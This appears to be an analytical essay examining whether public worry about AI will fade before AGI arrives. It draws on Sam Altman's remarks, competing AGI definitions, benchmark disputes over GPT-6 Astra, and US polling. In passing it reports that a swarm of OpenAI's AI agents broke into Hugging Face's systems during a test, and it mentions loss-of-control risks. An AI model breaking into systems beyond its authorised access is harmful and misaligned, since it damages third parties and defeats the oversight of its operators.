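# Will public concern about AI fade before AGI arrives? The prediction and the reasoning behind it

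## What Altman has said about AGI and public alarm

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He co-founded it in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and make it benefit everyone. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Since January 2024, Altman has said in several interviews and essays that AGI will arrive with surprisingly little upheaval. Some people have concluded from this that public worry about AI will have died down by the time AGI exists. He has not said that in any of the remarks they usually cite, and what he said in the autumn of 2026 is hard to reconcile with it.

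There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the charter also left it to the company's non-profit board to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision mattered financially because Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Altman is impatient with the definition. "I don't think anybody agrees anymore what AGI means," he said in January 2024. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) records that when an interviewer put a version of the charter's wording to him in September 2026, he accepted it but added that fussing over the exact line can make people "lose the magnitude of what's happening".

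Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Altman expects a long period of development between AGI and superintelligence, and much of what he says about danger depends on that gap. His phrase "the AGI moment" refers to when AGI first exists, whether or not anyone notices.

### The warnings of 2023

Altman warned about AGI before he began playing it down. In February 2023 he published an essay on OpenAI's site, "Planning for AGI and Beyond", in which he wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI (one whose goals differ from what people want) "could cause grievous harm to the world". The essay also said AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", a passage that Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* quotes. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee, "I think if this technology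 goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Beebom later contrasted this statement with his milder remarks.

That October, Altman also said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

Altman's essay of February 2023 already contained the idea that powerful AI would arrive gradually. He wrote that OpenAI expected such AI to speed up the rate of progress in the world, and thought it better for people "to adjust to this incrementally". He later gave the idea more weight and sounded calmer about where AI would lead.

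### Davos, January 2024

Altman's most quoted line on the subject comes from an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. He said that when we reach AGI, "the world will freak out for two weeks", and then people "will go back to do human things". He expected progress to be "surprisingly continuous", with each year's model a lot better than the last. In a separate conversation organised by Bloomberg, he said AGI "will change the world much less than we all think", and that the same is true of its effect on jobs.

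Minton Beddoes objected that if a decision by the board that AGI has arrived would end the commercial terms with Microsoft, then its arrival matters at least to the two companies on the stage. Altman answered that the charter gives the board a point at which to reconsider, and that "no one knows what happens next". That answer is odd alongside a forecast as precise as two weeks, and it suggests that "two weeks" was a figure of speech for "not long" rather than an estimate.

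VentureBeat described Altman's tone as "noticeably softened" and linked this to the change of board, since most of the directors who had been responsible for declaring that AGI had been reached were gone by then. The timing fits, but Altman had been arguing for gradual adjustment since at least the previous February, so the board fight can explain only part of the change.

Altman said something rather different on another Davos panel that week. Fareed Zakaria of CNN had asked the panel what humans would still do best once machines were smarter, and the discussion turned to what it would be like to live through the approach of AGI. *ChatGPT's creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Altman predicted more stress and tension in society as researchers got closer to AGI. With each step towards very powerful AI, he said, "everybody's character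 gets like +10 crazy points". His example was the week of his own dismissal, so he may have been thinking mostly of people inside the industry. Even so, his two Davos remarks together describe tension mounting on the way to AGI, a short burst of alarm when it comes, and then ordinary life, which means the alarm would not fade before AGI arrives.

Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), a clip from a talk at Stanford University a few months later, shows him answering a question about whether the biggest danger was a cataclysm or something more gradual. He said the subtle dangers worried him most because people are more likely to overlook them, and he was particularly concerned about whether society can adapt quickly enough to the long-term changes. He treated a lack of attention as part of the problem, although his Davos remarks had made a lack of lasting alarm sound like good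 news.

### "The AGI moment": late 2024 and 2025

In a podcast interview in autumn 2024, Altman imagined people looking back on AGI some years later. In that scenario, the AGI moment "came and went" and society changed "surprisingly little", even though the technology was moving very fast.

Altman went further on 4 December 2024, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at The New York Times' DealBook Summit (*Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society*, 2024). According to Alex Heath's report in The Verge, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". He said that many of the "safety concerns" that OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". The world would carry on in mostly the same way, he said, things would grow faster, and there would then be "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

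Heath thought Altman was trying to lower expectations, and there was a commercial reason to do so. If AGI is a modest milestone, OpenAI can declare it without much fuss, and the declaration would change its terms with Microsoft. Beebom reported that many analysts saw the shift of emphasis from AGI to superintelligence in that light. *The Next Frontier*, Video Highlight's summary of the recording, suggests that the remark came up during a discussion of what AGI would mean for the Microsoft deal. Altman may have believed what he said, but he had a stake in people accepting his statements about how little AGI will matter.

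The passage is also less explicit than many summaries of it. Altman said that the dangers don't come at the AGI moment and that a long continuation follows, but he did not say, in the quoted words, that the dangers come during that continuation. McKay inferred this in *OpenAI's Altman*, writing that the most dangerous challenges may lie on the way to superintelligence. That is the natural reading, and it fits the 2023 essay, where the "grievous harm" came from a superintelligent system.

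Altman made the argument again in two 2025 essays on his blog. In "Three Observations", published in February, he wrote that the world would not change all at once and that life in the short run would go on much as before, but that the long-run changes to society and the economy would be enormous. "The Gentle Singularity", published in June, takes its title from an old name for the point at which technological progress runs away beyond human control or prediction. Altman argued that the take-off had already begun and that it felt gentle from the inside, as people get used to each marvel and soon expect the next. He was not answering an interviewer in either essay, so these are the most considered versions of the view. In both he describes how daily life will feel, but he does not forecast how many people will be worried.

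On 8 October 2025, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released a long interview, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, in which Altman gave something closer to evidence. Erik Torenberg, a partner at the firm, asked what models would be able to do within a couple of years that they could not do yet. Altman began with the Turing test, the old proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people talking with it cannot tell it from a person. The test had seemed impossibly far off for decades. Then it "went whooshing by", he said, and "the world freaked out for like a week, two weeks", and then everything just went on. He thought the same thing was happening with AI doing science.

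At Davos, Altman had predicted a fortnight of alarm over AGI. Now he was describing a fortnight of alarm that had already happened, and using it as a reason to expect the same with AGI. The argument has some merit, but it is weak because it rests on a single precedent and on his own impression of how long the excitement lasted. Something he said earlier in the same interview points the other way. He told Torenberg that before ChatGPT, OpenAI would talk about AGI and people would answer that it wasn't happening or that they didn't care. "And then all of a sudden they really cared," he said. On that account, people began to take the technology seriously because they saw it at work. He concluded that society and technology have to develop together, which is the thinking behind OpenAI's policy of releasing models step by step.

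In the better-known line from the interview, Altman applied the same view to AGI itself. Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready* quotes him as saying that "AGI will come, it will go whooshing by", that it "won't actually be the singularity", and that people and societies are far more adaptable than we think. He also says that the absence so far of "a really scary giant risk" does not mean there will never be one, and that he expects "some bad stuff to happen", as it did with earlier technologies.

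### The change of tone in 2026

By early 2026 Altman was telling audiences that the world was not prepared. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* quotes him calling the pace of development "stressful and anxiety-inducing" and reports that progress inside the leading labs had been faster than he expected.

The change was uneven, though. On a podcast with David Senra in late August, Altman criticised AI companies for frightening people too much with talk of extinction and lost jobs while failing to explain the benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. He wanted them to talk instead about personal freedom and people starting small businesses.

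A few days later, on 2 September, Altman spoke to Axios reporters at a summit of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the models OpenAI was about to release. A few weeks earlier, the company had found that a swarm of its own AI agents had broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, during a test. In Mike Allen's *Axios interview* (2026), Altman said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". But he did not want to "go too doomer", and said it had "all gone quite well so far", better than people had expected. He also said that progress on safety, rather than on capability, would probably set the pace from then on.

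On 11 September, Altman spoke to Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with human lives. Shontell (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that worry about AI had reached "a fever pitch", and compared the week to February 2020, when the public began to take the coronavirus seriously. Altman told her he was "mostly grateful" that more people were grappling with the issues and called it "a conversation that the world is overdue for". He did not try to calm the alarm or predict that it would pass.

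Altman made the remark that drew headlines a few days later at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, after the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, asked him what had been going on. The News International's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'* (2026), published on 16 September, presented his answer as a concession that people are right to fear AI. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'the world is right to be afraid'*, he was referring more narrowly to a "real fear" he had just described, that some AI companies "could get too much power and be able to influence the economy". In the same conversation, he also spoke about AI itself going wrong, calling the Hugging Face break-in "obviously a terrifying incident" and saying it "doesn't take as much imagination as it used to" to see how things could go badly. He said more capable models had people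 paying more attention than ever before.

That last observation is hard to reconcile with Altman's calmer remarks of 2024 and 2025, in which he described each new capability as causing a brief stir and then becoming normal. At Dreamforce, he said attention was rising because capability was growing. Both accounts could be true of different periods or different people, but Altman has not said how they fit together.

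In October 2026, another of Altman's remarks circulated without its context. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*, published on 8 October, carried the words "the world should accept some bad things happening" in its headline. The quotation came from an interview with POLITICO, which had posted it on 4 October. The interviewer had asked how OpenAI differs from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow the pace of development. According to *'Freaking Insane'* in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Altman argued for putting the technology into people's hands and accepted that some harm would follow "as society figures out the resilience". Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'* reports that he meant hacks, scams and misuse, and that he said he did not accept the most extreme risks, such as a serious loss of control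 over AI systems. He was describing what society should tolerate and did not predict how people would come to feel about AI. The immediate response was anger, and Common Dreams published a page of angry reactions.

In November, Altman told the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani that American scepticism about the power of technology companies was probably good in some ways but had "gone a little far", NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"* reports. When Shamani asked about the biggest risks of superintelligence, Altman named two. One was that people could lose control to AI, perhaps by accident, in such a way that "we can't get it back", according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. The other was that one person, company or country could become far too powerful. On 19 November, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that Altman, in a joint appearance with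 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four.

### Where the prediction of fading worry comes from

Altman does not predict in any of these statements that worry about AI will fade before AGI arrives. That prediction is an interpretation of his words, and much of it seems to come from the ambiguity of "concern", which can mean either a danger or worry about one. At DealBook he plainly used it to mean dangers, saying that the things OpenAI and others had warned about would not happen at the AGI moment. Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* paraphrased this as the AGI moment not featuring the safety concerns, which is close to what he said. Its paraphrase was less faithful by the time of the a16z interview, when Windows Central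 wrote that many users and regulators had raised concerns about privacy and security, and that according to Altman "these concerns won't be experienced" when AGI arrives. A reader could easily take that to mean that nobody will be worried any more.

Altman's Davos remark can also be misread as predicting that most public concern will fade before AGI arrives. He said people would freak out when it arrived and get over it in two weeks, and people don't freak out over something that has stopped bothering them.

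Some people think AGI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, Brockman declared "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, also called the model AGI. Altman told Fortune that people can focus too much on whether AGI has arrived. But if Brockman and Huang are right, AGI arrived within days of what Shontell called a fever pitch of worry, and the prediction that concern would fade first has already failed.

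## The prediction laid out premise by premise

People who say that worry about AI will be over by the time AGI arrives usually conflate four predictions. The small-change claim is that daily life will look much the same when AGI arrives. The late-danger claim is that the serious dangers come after AGI, on the way to superintelligence. The short-alarm claim is that people will be alarmed when AGI arrives but will soon return to ordinary life. The fading claim is that public concern will already have declined before AGI arrives. Altman has made the small-change and short-alarm claims outright and has come close to making the late-danger claim, but the fading claim comes from his readers.

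None of these claims follows from any of the others. The table shows this with four ways a ten-year period could go if AGI first exists in year five. In each, only one of the claims is true.

| The only true claim | Worry in years one to four | Daily life in year five | First serious danger | Worry after AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-change | Rises | Much as in year four | Year four | Stays high for years |
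| Late-danger | Rises | Jobs and schools in upheaval | Year nine | Stays high for years |
| Short-alarm | Rises | Jobs and schools in upheaval | Year four | Gone within a month |
| Fading | Falls from year two | Jobs and schools in upheaval | Year four | Returns and stays high |

Some of these histories are more plausible than others. It is hard to imagine people calming down within a month while their coworkers are losing their jobs, for example. But all four are internally consistent, so evidence for one claim doesn't support another without an explanation of how they are connected. The short-alarm and fading claims can both be true only if concern fades, returns when AGI arrives, and then fades again.

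Altman's DealBook sentence makes the claims easy to confuse, because "safety concerns" can mean hazards, as he almost certainly intended, or people's worries about them. The two readings can even conflict, because someone who believes the worst hazards lie a few years beyond AGI has good reason to worry more when AGI arrives and those hazards are close. Neither reading implies that worry will decline before then, since a person who is calm in year five may have been calm all along.

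The late-danger claim looks weaker than it did in 2024. OpenAI still places the gravest danger after AGI. Its late-2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, is mostly about superintelligence and proposes limits on how much smarter than people such systems may become, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But OpenAI also writes there that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. And Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Whether or not Astra counts as AGI, then,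 at least one serious danger arrived no later than AGI. The late-danger claim now applies only to the very worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control.

### The argument for fading

The best case for the fading claim starts from things Altman has said, or things close to them:

1. AGI arrives gradually, with no marked moment.
2. Daily life changes little at that time.
3. Public concern follows visible change.
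4. So concern will be low when AGI arrives.

Suppose all three premises are true and half the population is worried about AI a year before AGI exists. If people become more worried only when they see things change, and they see little change, then about half will still be worried when AGI arrives. The premises therefore rule out a sudden jump in concern, but they don't imply that concern will be low or will fall.

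A defender could read the third premise more strongly, so that the amount of concern at any time matches the amount of change people can see at that time. But if AI advances gradually, the years before AGI contain no more visible change than the year it arrives. By the same rule, concern should have been low in those years too, with no high level to decline from. Yet concern was not low in September 2026, if Shontell was right about the fever pitch. Either people could already see a great deal of change, which counts against the premise that daily life changes little, or they were worried about things they had not seen, which counts against the premise that concern follows visible change.

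A defender of the prediction needs another premise to show that concern will decline. People might get used to AI, other problems might take their attention, or the feared harms might keep failing to appear. Any of these could happen, but each is a claim about how concern changes over time and needs its own evidence, because the way AGI arrives doesn't settle whether concern will fade.

### What counts as AGI, and who decides

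Whether AGI arrives gradually depends partly on how people define it. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". That work consists of thousands of tasks, and AI overtakes people at different tasks in different years, so AGI in this sense could hardly arrive on a single day. Someone would have to decide when AI had overtaken people at enough tasks to count as "most".

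OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, criticised both versions in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. She said the charter's version builds in a judgement about which work is valuable, and that this depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also asked which humans the systems would be smarter than, at what tasks and with what tools.

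ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine intelligence, sets a much higher bar in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This requires "any" skill rather than "most", and it is about learning rather than performance. A system could outperform people at most paid work after enormous amounts of training and still fail because it learned each job far more slowly than a person would. On this definition AGI comes later, perhaps by many years, so public concern has longer to rise or fall first.

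For a while, OpenAI and Microsoft also had a financial definition of AGI. Microsoft's licence stopped at AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when OpenAI had reached it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording over the years. According to documents The Information obtained in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test has little to do with intelligence, since a system could outthink every living scientist and still fail by earning too little, or pass because it had a narrow but profitable skill such as selling advertisements.

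In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, which made a declaration matter less. The companies revised the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* states that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a fixed total. Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported that it was gone.

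This bears on the first premise because a panel verdict would have been a marked moment, with a date, a finding and probably a legal dispute. Since April 2026, no contract between the two companies has called for one. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

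Four scholars at the University of California San Diego think the lack of a boundary doesn't matter much. They argued in a comment for the journal Nature that AGI has already arrived, as Erika Johnson of the university reports. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, sets out their reasoning. People can tell that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums, without needing an exact line between the two. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and the scholars think we should judge machines the same way. They think no single test settles the matter, but evidence builds up. If they are right, AGI can exist for some time before most people agree that it does, which is the kind of arrival the first premise describes.

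However, the premise combines two claims, that the technology advances gradually and that nobody marks the moment AGI arrives. Brockman's launch of Astra shows that the first can be true when the second is false, because a company can mark the moment itself with a press briefing. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected, then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler complained that every headline would carry that phrase and make it seem as if the whole world were about to change overnight, which he thought would only feed the backlash against AI.

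People can also create a marked moment for themselves. At Davos in 2024, Benioff expected that users would at some point suddenly feel they were dealing with something "almost like a digital person" and would ask whether they trusted it, according to Fortune (2024). That moment would be private and could come at a different time for each person.

### A milestone that passed quietly

Altman himself chose the Turing test as the precedent. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, first released the best-known study of it in 2025, and it has since appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Earlier experiments with language models had used a simpler version, in which a judge talks to one partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen used Alan Turing's original three-party version, in which each judge held two text conversations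 side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to pick the person after five minutes. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them undergraduates at the university and the others recruited online.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, as the human, rather than the actual person, 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Judges picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was not statistically different from the people it competed with. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. In a separate replication, judges had 15 minutes instead of five.

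Those high scores depended on a prompt in which the researchers told the two successful models to play a particular character with a specific way of writing. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%, well below chance. Bergen said the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so. He also thinks the test now measures how humanlike a machine is rather than how intelligent, because the models won by making the sort of mistakes people make.

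Researchers are still running new versions of the test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes one in Finnish, a language in which its researchers had expected imitation to be harder. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Guessing would produce about the same result, but 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges had some skill.

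The test therefore fits the first premise quite well. It is hard to name the day machines passed it, because the answer depends on the model, the prompt, the length of the conversation and perhaps the language. The main evidence that public excitement soon faded is Altman's own recollection that it lasted a week or two.

It is a weaker guide to how people will react to AGI. By the time the result came out, millions of people had been chatting with such systems for a couple of years, and specialists no longer thought that passing proved much. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that leading models could fool judges and still miscount the letters in "strawberry". More importantly, a machine doesn't take anybody's job by passing for human in a five-minute chat. Jones worries that people can no longer be sure whom they are talking to online,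 but that harm builds up slowly and is hard to trace to the test. AGI, as the charter defines it, outperforms people at their work, so they have more to lose from it and may be slower to dismiss it.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, became part of the argument about whether AGI had arrived. The test is a set of small, abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and made sure that people could solve every game. It recorded whether they finished and how many actions they took, because someone who understands a game wastes fewer moves.

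Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and each model selects which notes to carry forward from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter lets a model use memory features designed by its maker, which allowed Astra to keep its hidden reasoning between steps and compress long histories. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

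Brockman posted that the test was now "saturated", meaning that it could no longer be used to tell good systems apart. OpenAI's launch page carried a comment from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. His comment was only about the benchmark, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike the real world. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where Astra still failed more than a third of the time.

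The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's higher score, 99.9%, with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. The harness can affect the score more than the amount of reasoning the model does. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning turned off, far above its best result in the Standard harness. With a harness built by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring about 30% to clearing every level.

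Astra's result is still important. A rise from 7.8% to 62.7% under the same conditions is very large, and ARC Prize described Astra as a step change. It had wrongly expected efficient play to remain a dividing line between people and machines. The sudden jump on this test counts against the view that progress is smooth. But the test measures how well a system learns unfamiliar games, so the jump doesn't show that AI has improved as much at everything else. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that the test covers only a specific part of general intelligence. He said he would be very surprised if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

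Under OpenAI's own definition, the relevant evidence is how well the system does paid work, and there was less of that evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch left out one of OpenAI's benchmarks of economic work. The Next Web reports that in evaluations by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra improved on long pieces of knowledge work but fell back by a similar amount on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. It also did worse than before on banking support and some scientific programming. Under the charter's definition, these mixed results should count for more than a score on puzzle games.

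Within hours of Huang's post that "AGI has arrived", Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, criticizes both men. Huang never defined AGI. Marcus had helped write a definition, but here he relied on a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thought looked more like superintelligence. The September dispute partly supports the first premise. Although there was no agreed moment of arrival, one was loudly announced, and it came with a visible jump in at least one capability.

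### How much daily life changes

The claim that little will change sounds almost contradictory under the charter's definition of AGI, because a system that outperforms people at most paid work ought to change paid work. According to Heath, Altman told the DealBook audience that economic disruption would take "a little longer than people think" because society has a lot of inertia. Maybe not that much would change in the first couple of years, Altman said, and then maybe a lot would.

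The argument is reasonable. A firm that buys access to a better model still has to choose which tasks to give it, connect it to the firm's own software, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. A hospital or a court has to do all that under rules written for people. Most of these steps take about as long with a brilliant model as with a mediocre one. Siegler remarked that AGI was supposedly here but his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport. OpenAI also released Astra to a limited set of organisations at first, so most people could not use it on the day Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

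But some of the inertia comes from the technology, and better technology can remove it. Brockman told reporters that having people write connectors, the software that joins an AI system to other programs, had been holding the industry back. Astra can operate a computer through its screen, filling in forms and moving between programs as an employee would, so it may not need a connector for each one. If that works reliably in real offices, which the launch demonstrations don't establish, firms could adopt the next few models faster than they adopted the last few.

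The available figures suggest that AI use has spread widely and very unevenly. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024, according to McKay. The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) reports a November 2026 interview in which Altman measured use in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. He said that six years earlier the heaviest user inside OpenAI had consumed about 100,000 tokens a month, which was now roughly the average per person worldwide. The top user now consumed about 500 billion. These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside it seems to have checked them.

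The worldwide average of a hundred thousand tokens per person each month is about the length of a novel, but use is very uneven. The top user consumes about five million times the average, and a small number of such users can raise the average a lot. Use also varies by country. Altman said that about 80% of young people in the United Arab Emirates were using ChatGPT. Their daily lives have surely changed somewhat, though perhaps not in a way they would call upheaval.

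Usage figures also can't show what is happening to jobs. In the same interview, Altman said that during 2026 AI had gone from mostly trailing the best scientists to mostly outperforming them, and that it could now do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs. An employer whose staff can hand a third of their tasks to AI might dismiss a third of them, keep them all and get more done, or stop hiring beginners. Dismissals would immediately change daily life for many people. Keeping everyone might be barely noticeable outside the office. Not hiring beginners would mainly affect people looking for their first job, and everyone else could still say that not much had changed. Altman's statement is consistent with all three outcomes, so it doesn't establish whether the small-change claim is true of work.

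The inertia argument also applies only for a limited time. Altman expected a couple of quiet years and then possibly a great deal of change. If AGI arrived with Astra, the quiet period would last until about autumn 2028. If it arrived a year or two earlier, as some people think, the quiet period is nearly over or has already ended. So the second premise is plausible around the time AGI arrives and becomes less plausible each year after. This is enough for the argument, which concerns only the time of arrival, but it is no reason to expect calm to last.

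### Worry about things that have not happened

The third premise has some truth, because people find a capability they can see more convincing than a forecast. Altman says that people paid little attention when OpenAI talked about AGI before ChatGPT, and began to care once they could use ChatGPT themselves.

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, worry rose without any such change in people's lives. Hugging Face runs a website where software developers share AI models and data. Hardly anyone apart from its staff and some of its users had reason to notice the attack at the time, and no ordinary household had to do anything differently. Yet Axios reported in September that worries about the pace of AI had grown louder since OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. People were reacting to what the incident implied about later systems. A reporter's impression is weaker evidence than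 a poll, but the disclosure is unlikely to have calmed anyone.

The argument reaches its conclusion only if "visible change" shifts in meaning partway through. The second premise is that daily life changes little. If "visible change" in the third premise means change in daily life, the two premises fit together, but the Hugging Face break-in counts against the third. A defender could fairly reply that the break-in was itself a visible change, because people saw it on the news. If the phrase covers anything people see or read about, the break-in no longer counts against the third premise. But then little change in daily life no longer implies low concern, because the news can be frightening in a year when work and home stay the same.

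Altman seems to accept that people can worry about harms they haven't experienced. In August 2026 he complained that AI companies had frightened people with talk of extinction and lost jobs, and most of the people he had in mind had not lost a job to AI. His 2024 prediction that stress would mount as researchers got closer to AGI also assumes that people respond to what they think is coming.

Visible change can start people worrying, but a lack of it doesn't reliably stop them, so the premise probably explains why concern rises better than why it fades. A lack of visible change also isn't very reassuring when the danger would come all at once. A town below a weak dam looks the same every day until the dam fails, and residents who have read the engineer's report have good reason to worry the whole time.

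### Turning it into a prediction that could fail

Another problem with the fading claim is that nobody can date the arrival of AGI. Windows Central reports that Altman proposed on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree AGI "went whooshing by" at some point. Shortly before Astra's release, he said on another podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it wouldn't matter. Brockman imagined people looking back in a couple of years and deciding that AGI had arrived around the time of Astra. ARC Prize thinks there isn't enough evidence to call Astra AGI, and Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test.

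Because there are so many possible dates for AGI's arrival, supporters of the fading claim can always avoid being proved wrong. If concern is high today, they can say AGI hasn't arrived yet. If concern falls next year, they can decide afterwards that AGI arrived that year. Critics can cheat in the same way by insisting on September 2026 as the arrival date because people were so worried then. If either side picks the date after looking at the level of concern, the opinion data can't be used to test the claim.

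A version that could fail would have to fix the date, the population and the size of the fall in advance. It might go like this:

In each of the last two surveys before AGI arrives, the share of American adults who say they are worried about AI will be at least ten percentage points below the highest share in any earlier survey in the same series. All surveys in the series have the same pollster and question wording. AGI counts as having arrived on the day an independent panel, appointed in advance, finds that an AI system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If the panel has made no such finding by the end of 2035, the prediction expires without being tested.

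The details are open to argument, but each makes the outcome harder to dispute. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone can move a result near 50% by about three points either way, and the difference between two such surveys by more than four, so a fall of two or three points would mean little. A fall of ten points is well outside that range. Requiring two surveys guards against a single unusual month. The panel is based on an idea that Microsoft and OpenAI adopted in October 2025 and then dropped, but this panel could act without waiting for a declaration from OpenAI. It would need to publish its list of occupations and its standard of proof before it started, or its members would end up having the same argument over the date.

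The choice of definition would still affect the result. ARC Prize's standard requires a system to learn any skill as efficiently as a person does. AGI would probably arrive later by that standard than by the charter's, and concern could fall or recover in between. The panel should therefore apply both definitions and record two dates. If the prediction were true for only one of them, its supporters would have to say which kind of AGI they had meant.

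## How public concern is measured, and how it has moved since 2021

Testing whether concern about AI is fading requires asking the same question year after year. Pollsters have done this in the United States since November 2021, and the non-partisan Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the results. In June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. No earlier reading is higher, so by this measure concern has not faded. Other questions about AI produce figures from 1% to about 80%, but they measure different things, and one can fall while another rises.

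### What a pollster can ask

The level of concern is how many people say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks. Intensity is how strongly they feel, and salience is how readily people name AI as an important problem without being prompted. Pollsters also ask whether people expect AI to harm them personally and whether they want the government to regulate it. Action, such as voting on the issue or joining a protest, is harder to measure because a survey records only what people say they have done or mean to do.

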